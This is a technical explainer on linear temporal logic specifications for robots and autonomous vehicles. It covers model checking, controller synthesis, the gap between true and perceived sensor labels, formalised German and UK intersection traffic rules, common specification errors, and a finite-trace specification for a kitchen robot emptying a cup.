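# Linear temporal logic specifications for autonomous vehicles and robots, and the problem of grounding their propositions in noisy sensor data

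## Linear temporal logic and what a proof about a robot covers

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how true-or-false facts change over a sequence of time steps. An engineer can use it to state that a car never enters a junction on a red light, or that a delivery robot returns to its charger again and again. A specification is a formula, or a set of formulas, that every run of the machine must satisfy. Software can prove that a controller, the component that chooses the machine's actions, meets the specification in every run of a mathematical model.

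Linear temporal logic began as a tool for checking programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted a notion of correctness that would fit software such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and never return a final result to check. He concentrated on invariance, where a property holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one situation always leads sooner or later to another, as when a system grants every request. He also showed that a mechanical procedure can decide whether an eventuality holds in a system with finitely many states. He defined a system broadly, as a set of states, a starting state, and a relation fixing which state may follow which, and he listed robot-driving programs among the things this definition covers.

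A robot such as a self-driving car has to infer from camera images that a light is red, and the inference is sometimes wrong. Operating systems mostly avoid this difficulty because they read values such as request flags from their own memory. Grounding means specifying how a statement such as "the light is red" gets its truth value from sensor data. Most proofs about robots take these truth values as given.

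### Propositions, labels and traces

The smallest unit of an LTL formula is an atomic proposition, a statement that is true or false at each time step. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives "traffic light is green" as an example. "The light is either green or red" is not atomic, because it splits into two simpler statements. Some propositions depend only on the robot ("the robot is in the lab"), some only on its surroundings ("there is a cup on the table"), and some on both ("the robot is at a safe distance from a human"). The truth value often comes from a predicate, a test on measured quantities such as "speed is at most 0.1 m/s".

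If S is the set of states and AP the set of atomic propositions, a labelling function L: S → 2^AP assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it. A state can include position, heading, speed and the footprint of every other vehicle, but the labelling function reduces all of this to a true or false value for each proposition in a short list. As the system passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃, …, it produces the trace L(s₁) L(s₂) L(s₃) …, a sequence of sets of propositions. With AP = {red, enter}, a car that waits for two steps at a red light and enters when the light changes produces {red} {red} {enter}.

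In the formal model, the labelling function takes the robot's actual state as input, so its labels are always correct. A real robot has no direct access to that state, so its perception system computes labels at each step from lidar returns, camera frames and the outputs of learned models. Each run therefore has a true trace, which contains the propositions that held at each step, and a reported trace, which contains the labels the perception system computed. The controller receives only the reported trace.

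The definition of a step is a modelling choice. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) starts a new step whenever the set of true propositions changes, and mentions sampling at a fixed interval as an alternative. The choice changes what some formulas mean. If the software samples every 100 milliseconds, "at the next step" means a tenth of a second later, but if steps follow changes, it means at the next change, which could be an hour away. The choice also changes the effect of perception errors. When a camera misreads one frame of a steady red light, a change-based trace gains two extra steps and no longer lines up with the true trace, whereas fixed sampling keeps the two aligned.

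### The operators and their meaning

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with operators about time. Let σ = σ₁ σ₂ σ₃ … be an infinite trace, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i, and write σ, i ⊨ φ for "formula φ holds on σ at step i". An atomic proposition p holds at step i if p is in σᵢ. The formula ¬φ holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do. The temporal operators have these conditions:

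| Operator | Holds at step i when | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | σ, i+1 ⊨ φ | φ is true one step from now |
| φ U ψ (until) | σ, j ⊨ ψ for some j ≥ i, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j | ψ comes true at some point, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ holds at i, or σ, j ⊨ φ for every j ≥ i | φ stays true up to the point where ψ comes true, or for ever if ψ never does |
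| F φ (eventually) | σ, j ⊨ φ for some j ≥ i | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ (always) | σ, j ⊨ φ for every j ≥ i | φ is true now and at every later step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. Next and until are the basic operators. F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ. Many papers print X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box. Pnueli's original system had only F and G.

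Until and weak until are easy to confuse, and using the wrong one can put an obligation on the wrong party. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the specification for Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology built for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency. One requirement was that the vehicle enter its disabled state only after the organisers sent a disable command. This should be written with weak until, as (not disabled) W (disable command). Plain until would also require the organisers to send the command eventually, so a flawless run in which nobody disabled the car would count as a violation.

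The order of operators also matters. G ¬epoxy means that the robot is never on the epoxy-coated floor, while ¬G epoxy means only that it is off that floor for at least one step. The two are easy to confuse, and Tumova and colleagues print the second formula in an example where their explanation matches the first.

The formula p → q is true whenever p is false, so a trace in which "red" is never true satisfies G(red → ¬enter) whatever the car does. A perception system that never detects red lights would produce such traces.

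Useful requirements often nest the operators. G F charger means that the robot visits its charger infinitely often, and F G p means that p stays true from some step onward. The formula G(request → F response) expresses Pnueli's eventuality, meaning that a response follows every request. To make a robot visit a, then b, then c, an engineer can write (¬c U b) ∧ (¬b U a), which blocks c until b has happened and blocks b until a has happened. If the robot must also finish the sequence, the engineer can add F c.

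### Safety and liveness

A safety property rules out something bad, and any violation of it is complete after finitely many steps. Once a car has entered on red, no later action can make the trace satisfy G(red → ¬enter). A liveness property requires something good to happen, and it can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps. F enter, which requires the car to enter the junction at some point, is a liveness property, and so is G F charger. A formula can also combine the two kinds. For example, φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ, where the weak until φ W ψ is the safety part and F ψ is the liveness part.

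Specifications usually need both safety and liveness properties, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every rule about what it must not do at junctions. A recorded drive is finite, so it can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. An engineer who wants to test whether the car eventually enters the junction has to add a deadline, such as "the car enters within 60 seconds", which makes the requirement a safety property.

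Plain LTL cannot express deadlines in seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators, so F with the interval [0, 60] means "within 60 time units". Signal temporal logic (STL) also has these intervals, but it replaces propositions with threshold tests on real-valued signals. This makes it possible to compute a robustness value, which measures how far a trace is from violating or satisfying the formula. LTL over finite traces uses the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on traces that end, such as recorded drives.

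### Model checking

Model checking automatically searches all runs of a finite model for one that violates the specification. The model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states with an initial state, the possible moves between states, and a labelling function. For a driverless car, the engineer builds this model from smaller transition systems for the car's motion, the traffic light, the other road users and the controller. Where the surroundings could do more than one thing, the model has a move for each possibility.

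1. The checker negates the formula φ and translates ¬φ into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads an infinite trace one label set at a time and accepts it if some run of the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for ¬φ accepts exactly the traces that violate φ.
2. It combines the automaton with the model, controller included. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), with s a state of the model and q a state of the automaton. The product can move from (s, q) to (t, r) if the model can move from s to t and the automaton can move from q to r on reading the labels of t.
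3. It searches the product for an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a cycle. A run can go to such a state and then circle through it for ever, so the automaton accepts it. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call this a bad cycle.
4. If the search finds one, the checker drops the automaton half of each pair and returns the remaining sequence of model states as a counterexample. If it finds none, no trace of the model violates φ, and the proof is complete.

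Tripakis (2019), in *LTL Model Checking*, compares the automaton for ¬φ to a watchdog that observes the outputs of the design.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues run the procedure on a light that alternates between red and green, with the requirement G F green. The negation, F G ¬green, means that from some point on the light is never green. The automaton for the negation has a waiting state q₁ and an accepting state q₂, which it can enter on a red step and stay in only while the light is not green. The product has four states. The two that contain q₁ are not accepting. The pair (red, q₂) is reachable, but it lies on no cycle because the light turns green at the next step and q₂ has no transition for green. The pair (green, q₂) is unreachable. No accepted run exists, so the light satisfies the requirement.

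Real models are much larger. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the model grows quickly with every component the engineer adds. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and moves in the product.

Alice's developers used the model checker Spin on the module that passed commands to the brakes, throttle and gears, and that also had to obey the organisers' emergency commands to pause, run or disable. Spin found a counterexample in an early version, in which the module's internal state did not change as required after an emergency command. The developers then added assumptions to the model, and Spin verified the properties under those assumptions. One assumption was that the module receives every command, which they built in by using a single variable for both the command the organisers sent and the command the module received. The team then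 changed the vehicle's software to make the assumptions hold, storing incoming commands in a queue. Without the queue, the module would not have read a pause command that arrived in the middle of a processing cycle with a run command right behind it, and the car would not have stopped.

The proof succeeded once the model treated "sent" and "received" as the same fact, and the queue made them the same on the vehicle. Engineers can do that for messages between computers, but they have no comparable way to make a camera's classification of a traffic light match the light's colour. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that the guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system.

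### Synthesis and its assumptions

Synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that satisfies a specification under stated assumptions. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents an influential version for robots. It divides the atomic propositions by whether the controller sets them. The controller sets the robot propositions, which state the robot's region and current actions. Sensor propositions state what the sensors detect. The controller takes these as inputs and must handle whatever values arrive.

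The specification has the form φₑ → φₛ, where φₑ contains the assumptions about how the sensor propositions behave and φₛ contains the guarantees about what the robot does. Each formula specifies initial values, the changes allowed from one step to the next, and goals of the form G F p, which means that p is true infinitely often.

The algorithm treats constructing the controller as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment picks sensor values that φₑ allows, and then the robot picks its move. If the robot can win whatever the environment does, the algorithm outputs the winning strategy as an automaton, which serves as the controller. If the environment can win, the algorithm reports that no controller exists, which can expose a mistake in the rules. In one scenario, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. The first draft of the rules required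 it to start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse. Other rules required it to herd any dog it sensed and forbade herding a dog and a cat together. The robot could not follow all these rules if it sensed a dog and a cat at once, so the algorithm produced no controller until the rule about cats was changed.

Restricting the form of the formulas makes synthesis faster. Synthesis from arbitrary LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For the restricted class, the time grows with the cube of the number of states, although that number can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. In 2009, synthesizing an automaton with 50,000 states took about an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. The restricted class is less expressive than full LTL and excludes F G p, for example.

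Their running example is a robot that searches for a character called Nemo in a workspace of 12 regions. Nemo can be visible only in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If the robot finds him, it must stay where it is and turn on its camera, and if he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. There is a single sensor proposition, nemo, and the central assumption about it is

G((¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬r₈) → (X nemo ↔ nemo)),

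which means that the value of nemo cannot change while the robot is outside those four regions. The goals are G F(r₁ ∨ nemo) and its counterparts for regions 3, 5 and 8: keep visiting each of them unless Nemo is in view.

The guarantee no longer holds when an assumption fails, because φₑ → φₛ is true whenever φₑ is false. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, the automaton has no transition for that input and the execution will most likely halt. The same can happen if somebody picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. Those failures are visible, but a false sighting in region 5 is harder to catch because φₑ allows nemo to become true there. The robot stops, switches on its camera and films an empty region for as long as the detector keeps misfiring. The trace of sensor values still satisfies every formula in the specification, because the assumptions only restrict which values the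 sensor reports and don't require them to be correct.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues explicitly assume perfect sensors, which "always provide the correct and accurate state of the world", and leave relaxing that assumption to future research.

### A red light that the car reports as green

An example with four time steps at a traffic light shows what goes wrong without that assumption. The specification is G(red → ¬enter), where "enter" means that the car crosses the stop line during the step. The controller makes the car wait while the perception system reports red, and enter at the first step when it does not. The light stays red for all four steps, but the perception system misreads it, only at step 3.

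| Step | Light | Report | Car | True trace | Reported trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | waits | {red} | {red} |
| 2 | red | red | waits | {red} | {red} |
| 3 | red | green | enters | {red, enter} | {enter} |
| 4 | red | red | is past the line | {red} | {red} |

On the reported trace, red → ¬enter holds at every step. The car does not enter at steps 1, 2 and 4, and "red" is absent at step 3, so the implication is true there whatever the car does. If the car crosses no further stop line, the reported trace satisfies the specification. The true trace violates it at step 3, and because the specification is a safety property, no later step can undo the violation.

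The controller has no bug. A model checker that takes the reported colour as the value of "red" will prove it correct, and the proof is valid. It shows that every reported trace satisfies G(red → ¬enter). The result also holds for the true trace if the reported labels match the true ones at every step, but if even one differs, the proof alone does not guarantee it. The violation would not appear in the car's log if the log contains only reported labels.

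Some formulas don't require the labels to be fully accurate. Here the perception system only needs to report red whenever the light is red. A false negative, a true proposition reported as false, can send the car into the junction, while a false positive, red reported at a green light, only makes it wait. But the same false positive can violate a liveness requirement such as G(¬red → F enter), which says that the car must eventually enter once the light is no longer red. If the perception system always reports red, the reported trace satisfies this formula because ¬red never holds in it, but the car violates the formula in the world by waiting forever at a green light.

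An engineer can model the gap between the light and the report of it by using separate propositions, "red" for the light and "seen_red" for the report, and allowing them to differ. When the same controller is checked against G(red → ¬enter), the model checker now returns a run like the one in the table as a counterexample. If the light may be red at any step, the report may be wrong at any step, and the car has no other source of information, only controllers that never enter pass. Adding the assumption G(red → seen_red) restores the proof and gives the perception system a written requirement that somebody can test.

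No camera-based detector meets that assumption at every step of every drive. Engineers estimate a detector's error rates with a confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each class for each true class. Tumova and colleagues conclude that when the model treats perception noise as random, the specification or the guarantee has to be probabilistic.

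## Writing the specification for an intersection

The formula G(red → ¬enter) covers only part of the law on traffic lights. German law also restricts what drivers may do on yellow and permits a right turn on red at intersections with a green arrow sign. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) expresses five rules at this level of detail in metric temporal logic (MTL), which allows time limits. The rules cover stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority signs and left turns.

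### From the statute to the formula

The procedure has five steps. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) had used the first four for motorways.

1. Extract the rule from its legal sources. In Germany these are the road traffic regulations (the StVO), court decisions, legal commentaries and the advice of lawyers.
2. Make the vague terms precise, still in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check the result against the law for human drivers.
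3. Define the predicates and functions that the precise version needs, in a form that other rules can reuse.
4. Combine them into a formula that matches the precise sentence.
5. Run the formula on recorded traffic and examine the violations.

The regulations require a driver at a stop sign to stop and give way. For a program, the rule must also specify where the car must stop, for how long, and what speed counts as stopped. The precise version of the rule requires the car to stand in front of the stop line for a minimum time before it enters the intersection. Maierhofer and colleagues set that time to three seconds, but users can change it.

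Extraction also means deciding which sentences are binding. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into a restricted English that computers can process, separates rules containing the word MUST from the rest. It ties the MUST rules to statutes, so breaking one is an offence, while most of the others describe what a good driver does. In Rule 171, drivers MUST stop behind the line at a stop sign, but the instruction in the next sentence, to wait for a safe gap, has no MUST. An engineer who merges the two sentences into one formula loses the distinction between the legal requirement and the guidance.

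### The stop-sign rule

The stop-sign rule, R-IN1, is

G((passing_stop_line ∧ at_stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) → O(G[0, 3 s] (stop_line_in_front ∧ in_standstill)))

All the predicates describe the car under test. The operator O ("once") makes O φ true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. Under this specification, when the car crosses the line at a stop sign, it must already have stood still in front of the line for three seconds, unless a working traffic light controls the intersection.

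| Predicate | True when | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| stop_line_in_front | the line is ahead of the car and closer than a set distance | 1.0 m |
| passing_stop_line | stop_line_in_front is true now and false at the next step | none |
| in_standstill | the speed is within a tolerance of zero, which allows for measurement noise | 0.1 m/s |
| at_stop_sign | the map assigns a stop sign to the car's lane segment | none |
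| traffic_light | the map shows a traffic light ahead, and it is switched on | none |

R-IN1 applies only at the step when the car crosses the line, and it checks what the car did before then. A version with only future operators, such as G(stop_sign_ahead → (¬enter W stopped)), would penalise careful drivers. G restarts the obligation at every step, so a car that stops half a metre short of the line and then rolls forward would have to stop again, because the sign is still ahead of it while it rolls.

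The definitions of the predicates limit which violations the formula can catch. Suppose the software measures distance from the front bumper and takes ten samples a second. A car at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres between samples, so it can be 1.2 metres short of the line at one step and past it at the next. No sample then falls within the last metre, passing_stop_line is never true, and the car satisfies R-IN1 even though it didn't stop at the stop sign.

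O also has no time limit, so a three-second stop at one stop line would count at every later one. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the evaluated scenario contains only one intersection and point out that a real vehicle can update the scenario frequently. An engineer who runs R-IN1 over a whole drive has to exclude stops at earlier intersections.

### The traffic-light rule and the priority rules

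The traffic-light rule, R-IN2, repeats the same condition for each direction of travel. For a direction d, let

must_stop(d) = light(d, red) ∨ (light(d, yellow) ∧ (can_stop S ¬light(d, yellow)))

With this abbreviation, the rule is

G(((turning_left ∧ must_stop(left)) ∨ (going_straight ∧ must_stop(straight)) ∨ (turning_right ∧ must_stop(right) ∧ ¬green_arrow_sign)) → (¬in_intersection ∧ ¬passing_stop_line))

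The operator S means "since", so φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some step and φ has been true at every step after it. The predicate can_stop is true if the car can halt before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². In plain words, the car may not cross the line or be in the intersection while the light for its direction is red. The same applies on yellow if the car has been able to stop ever since the light turned yellow. Right turns at a green arrow sign are exempt, and a separate rule covers them.

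As printed, the yellow part of the formula accepts some crossings that the driver could easily have avoided. For example, a car at 36 km/h needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it is 25 metres from the intersection when the light turns yellow, the driver has room to stop but might keep going. Just before the line the car can no longer stop, so can_stop is false, the "since" condition fails, and the rule does not apply when the car crosses. Writing the condition as light(d, yellow) S (¬light(d, yellow) ∧ can_stop) would fix this, because it tests whether the car could stop at the last step before yellow.

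The three remaining rules, R-IN3 to R-IN5, forbid the car from entering the intersection if doing so would endanger a vehicle that has right of way. Maierhofer and colleagues decide right of way by giving each vehicle a number, with the higher number taking priority. A vehicle going straight on gets 5 if it has a priority-road sign, 3 if it has no sign, 2 if it has a give-way sign and 1 if it has a stop sign. If two vehicles have the same number, the one coming from the right goes first.

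"Endanger" also has a numerical definition, based on the area where the two paths cross. The car endangers another vehicle if it makes that vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres. It also endangers the other vehicle if that vehicle reaches the shared area within 1.0 second while the car is there, or if the car enters the area within 0.5 seconds of the other vehicle being there. Software can check these conditions directly on a recording, which contains every vehicle's later positions, but a car on the road has to predict those positions.

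### Tests on recorded and simulated traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users against the rules. The recordings came from two German intersections in inD, a dataset filmed by drone. Almost all the recorded vehicles followed the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% followed the stop-sign rule. Most of the vehicles that broke it rolled slowly through, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

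The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the stop sign. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed one, so the premise of R-IN1 was never true for them and they satisfied the rule vacuously. If 20 of every 100 vehicles had crossed a stop line, the 10 violations would mean half of the drivers facing a stop sign broke the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues do not report how many vehicles passed a stop sign, so readers cannot calculate the real rate.

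For traffic lights, the group used the simulator SUMO with randomly behaving traffic and random light cycles. About 18% of the simulated vehicles broke R-IN2, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Because the traffic was random, this figure does not estimate how often people run red lights. The group also built small test scenarios by hand, including one in which the rule flags a car that drives through a red light.

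In these tests, the drones recorded the vehicles from above, maps supplied the lanes and signs, and the simulator supplied the colours of the lights. None of the tests involved onboard perception, so the results show how the formulas behave when their inputs are nearly correct.

### What the rules leave out

Maierhofer and colleagues list their assumptions, and each one excludes situations that a car will meet at real intersections:

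- They ignore signals from police officers. An officer can wave traffic through a red light, which R-IN2 forbids, or hold up traffic at a green one, and none of the five rules would make the car stop.
- They leave out pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, buses and trams. A car can turn on green, satisfy all five rules, and hit a pedestrian who is crossing the side street.
- They assume an unobstructed view. The priority rules apply to each other vehicle in turn, so the software never checks them against a car that is hidden behind a parked van.
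- They do not cover congestion or waiting inside the intersection. On green, a car may enter even if the exit is full and it will block the cross traffic.

Some specifications include pedestrians. *μDrive* (2024) applies formalised Chinese traffic law to driving software. Under one of its rules, a vehicle may proceed on green, but a turning vehicle must not obstruct pedestrians or traffic going straight on. The paper reports a simulated crash in which the driving software Apollo had broken this rule. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, represent a pedestrian who wants to cross as a fixed object that takes up the whole width of the road. This means they don't have to model how the pedestrian moves, but the car cannot distinguish someone stepping off the kerb from someone who has almost reached the other side.

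*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark for driving software, has 19 rules, several of them about pedestrians and cyclists. One requires the car to brake if it is approaching a pedestrian faster than a set speed and is about to come within a set distance. Others set separate minimum distances for people on and off the road. These rules cover distance, speed and braking, but not who has to give way, so a specification for an intersection still needs a rule like the one in *μDrive*.

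Blocked views are harder to handle. On motorways, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues limit the car's speed so that it could avoid colliding with any vehicle beyond its field of view. A similar limit for pedestrians would make the car crawl past every parked vehicle on a city street, because a pedestrian could step out from behind any of them.

### LTL or MTL

LTL is enough when a rule depends only on the order of events. In their survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) give the example G(pedestrian_on_road → (slow_down U pedestrian_on_sidewalk)), which requires the car to slow down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. Weak until would be safer here, since the pedestrian may never reach the sidewalk. To require that the car stop within five seconds, the survey uses the metric temporal logic (MTL) formula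 slow_down U[0,5] stop. For a speed limit it uses signal temporal logic (STL), because speed is a real-valued signal.

The stop-sign rule needs a duration. An LTL version could require a standstill before the crossing, but a single time step would satisfy it. With ten samples a second, an engineer could require three seconds by writing the condition 31 times, each copy with one more X in front than the last. According to *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on checking the driving decisions of language models, conversion tools such as Spot can rewrite MTL traffic rules in LTL over finite traces. The resulting formula is tied to one sampling rate. MTL states the three seconds explicitly, which also makes the rule easier for a lawyer to check.

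### Separating the logic from the meaning of the predicates

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote rules for German dual carriageways in LTL. They keep two tasks apart, following earlier work by Rizaldi and colleagues: codification gives a rule its logical form, and concretization fixes what each predicate means in numbers. Every rule has the form G(premise → conclusion). The premise describes when the rule applies, and the engineer adds each legal exception to it in negated form. Their rule against passing on the right is

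G((¬diverging_lane ∧ ¬acceleration_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built_up ∨ motorway)) → ¬(behind ∧ X(behind U right U in_front)))

The conclusion forbids a sequence in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. The premise lists the situations in which German law allows this, such as dense traffic. The law doesn't define "dense" numerically, so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. Another team could choose a different threshold without changing the formula. Courts sometimes set the number. For example, the regulations require a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking, and courts have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, which Esterle and colleagues also apply to cars.

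These choices can change the results greatly. On recorded German traffic, Esterle and colleagues found that drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time. An earlier study of the same rule found a far lower rate, and they attribute the difference to the reaction time they included in their definition of "safe". A reader cannot tell from the formula G safe_distance alone which definition produced a given figure.

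A specification can also put nearly all of the law inside its predicates. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula F goal ∧ G rules ∧ G ¬danger for vehicles at an intersection with a central coordinator. The proposition "rules" stands for speed limits, lane restrictions and everything else in the traffic code. This is convenient for the paper's calculations, but anyone checking the car against the law has to inspect the definition of "rules".

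### Rules that conflict

Some traffic rules contradict each other. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) give the example of a red light, which forbids a driver to go, and a green arrow sign, which permits a right turn. If the law establishes which rule takes precedence, the engineer can write the exception into the premise, as R-IN2 does with ¬green_arrow_sign. The law does not always do this. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives the main carriageway right of way and also requires drivers on it to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, without making either rule an exception to the other.

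Events on the road can also bring rules into conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo driverless car whose path was suddenly blocked by a scooter rider falling onto the road. The car swerved into the next lane because it could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider. If a specification simply joins all its rules with "and", every action here violates it, and it does not rank swerving above hitting the rider.

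A rulebook solves this by ranking the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Chang and colleagues score a drive by giving each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and adding up the weights of the broken rules. Breaking one rule therefore always adds more to the score than breaking all the rules below it together. In their example, four rules have the weights 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that includes a collision (8) and passes too close to something on the right (1) scores 9. A drive that breaks all three lower rules scores only 6, so it counts as better than any drive with a collision.

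The ranking does not specify how to measure each violation. For the rule on keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues compare using the worst single violation with using the sum of all violations. Suppose one drive comes 0.5 metres too close to another vehicle at a single step, and a second drive comes 0.2 metres too close at five steps. The second drive scores better on the worst single violation (0.2 against 0.5), but the first scores better on the sum (0.5 against 1.0).

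Somebody also has to choose the order. Chang and colleagues compared theirs with a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories and reported good agreement. Alves and Schwammberger expect that the order will have to depend on the situation.

### Common errors

A missing "always" is easy to overlook. Schwammberger and Alves print Highway Code rule 171 in LTL as

stop_sign → G(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter)))

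The premise is not inside a G, so it applies only to the first step. If the drive begins on a road without a stop sign, the formula is true whatever the car does at later junctions. If the drive begins at a stop sign, the G in the conclusion requires the car to enter the junction again and again for ever, which is far too strict.

Missing brackets can have the same effect. *RepV* (2025), a paper on checking robot plans, gives the rule G pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity, where publishing a velocity means commanding the robot to move. By the usual convention, G applies only to "pedestrian", so the rule forbids the robot to move only if a pedestrian is present at every step of the run. The intended rule is presumably G(pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity).

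Another common error is to put a duty into the premise. Highway Code rule 170 tells drivers to watch out for road users who are crossing and to give way to them. Schwammberger and Alves print this part as G(watch ∧ cross → give_way). Under the usual operator precedence, the car has to give way only if it is watching and someone is crossing, so a car that never watches satisfies the formula vacuously. Writing it as G(watch ∧ (cross → give_way)) makes watching compulsory.

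An engineer can detect vacuous satisfaction by counting how often each premise is true. Esterle and colleagues did this for the rule that a driver changing lanes must keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. The premise is true only at the moment of the lane change, so violations were negligible as a share of the whole recording, even though about one lane change in four broke the rule. They also suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably means the formula is wrong.

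Leaving out an exception can make a specification too strict or too permissive. Without ¬green_arrow_sign, R-IN2 would count every legal right turn on red as a violation. A rule that lets cars go on green, with no exception for turning cars and pedestrians, would allow dangerous turns. Missing brackets can also change what a rule means. The published table of Esterle and colleagues omits the brackets around "¬built_up ∨ motorway" in the premise of the passing rule. Under the usual operator precedence, the rule then applies on every motorway, even in dense traffic, and its exceptions have no effect there.

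Long legal texts make all of these errors more likely. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words each, into LTL over finite traces. Four model-based translators produced formulas with the same meaning for 25% of the laws, compared with 87% for a standard set of requirements averaging nine words each. *NeuroSTAR* turns the competing formulas into automata, finds traces that one formula accepts and another rejects, and uses a language model to judge which of those traces fit the text of the law. The translators then revise their formulas. Afterward, the formulas for 89 of the 106 laws the team reviewed met a necessary condition for correctness.

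Engineers can use the same comparison on formulas they write by hand. For example, the two versions of the stop-sign rule differ on a trace in which a car stands at the line for three seconds, rolls forward for one step and then crosses. R-IN1 accepts this trace, and the version with weak until rejects it. A lawyer can say which result is right without reading either formula.

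## Writing the specification for a manipulation task

Traffic rules apply for as long as a car is driving, but most tasks for a robot arm come to an end. Once the cup is in the sink, the run is over and an engineer can judge it as a whole. The variant of LTL defined over finite traces suits such tasks.

An arm also causes more of the changes in its propositions than a car does. A cup is in the gripper because the gripper closed on it, whereas a traffic light changes regardless of what the car does. After most actions, the arm's controller can therefore predict which proposition should change next and check whether it did.

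The arm also blocks its own cameras. A gripper around a cup covers part of the cup, and the forearm may cover the rest, so the view is often worst while the arm is handling the object.

### LTL on traces that end

In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi define the operators relative to the last step of the trace. F φ means that φ holds at some step up to and including the last, and G φ means that it holds at every such step. X φ requires a next step, so it is false at the last step whatever φ is. A formula can therefore refer to the last step as ¬X true, which is abbreviated "last".

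Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F charger requires a robot to visit its charger infinitely often. On a finite trace, it only requires the robot to be at the charger at the last step, because no later visit is possible. F G charger means the same on a finite trace. G(request → F response) remains useful because it still requires a response to every request by the end of the trace.

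Finite traces also let us test whether the robot finishes the task, because a run that ends before the cup reaches the sink violates F in_sink.

### The cup task, clause by clause

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot: "Empty the cup, then put it in the sink, and never move while my hand is in the workspace." The specification needs five propositions:

- holding: the gripper holds the cup
- empty: the cup contains no liquid
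- in_sink: the cup rests in the sink and the gripper has let go
- hand: a person's hand is in the workspace
- moving: the arm is moving

The software samples them ten times a second.

**The cup ends up in the sink.** The formula F(last ∧ in_sink) requires the cup to be in the sink when the run ends. F in_sink would allow the arm to put the cup in the sink and take it out again.

**The arm empties the cup first.** An obvious version is ¬in_sink U empty, but it allows both propositions to become true at the same step. If the arm drops a full cup into the sink and the cup tips over and drains before the next sample, the run satisfies the formula. To exclude this, the engineer can write

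¬in_sink U (empty ∧ ¬in_sink)

which requires a step at which the cup is already empty and not yet in the sink.

**The arm does not drop the cup.** The instruction leaves this out because a person would take it for granted. The formula G(holding → (holding U in_sink)) requires the gripper to keep holding the cup until it is in the sink. It also forbids the arm from setting the cup down to get a better grip, which may be too strict.

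**The arm keeps still near a hand.** G(hand → ¬moving) demands that the arm be still at the very step when the hand appears, before the controller can react. G(hand → X ¬moving) gives it one step, a tenth of a second, to stop. But X is false at the last step, so this version counts a run as a violation if a hand is present at the end, even if the arm has stopped. The corrected clause is

G(hand → (last ∨ X ¬moving))

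An arm that needs longer to stop must either move more slowly near people or have a clause that allows more steps.

The full specification joins the four clauses with "and". It still doesn't state where the liquid should go, so a robot that pours coffee on the floor satisfies it. The engineer can add two more propositions and the clause G(tilted → over_sink).

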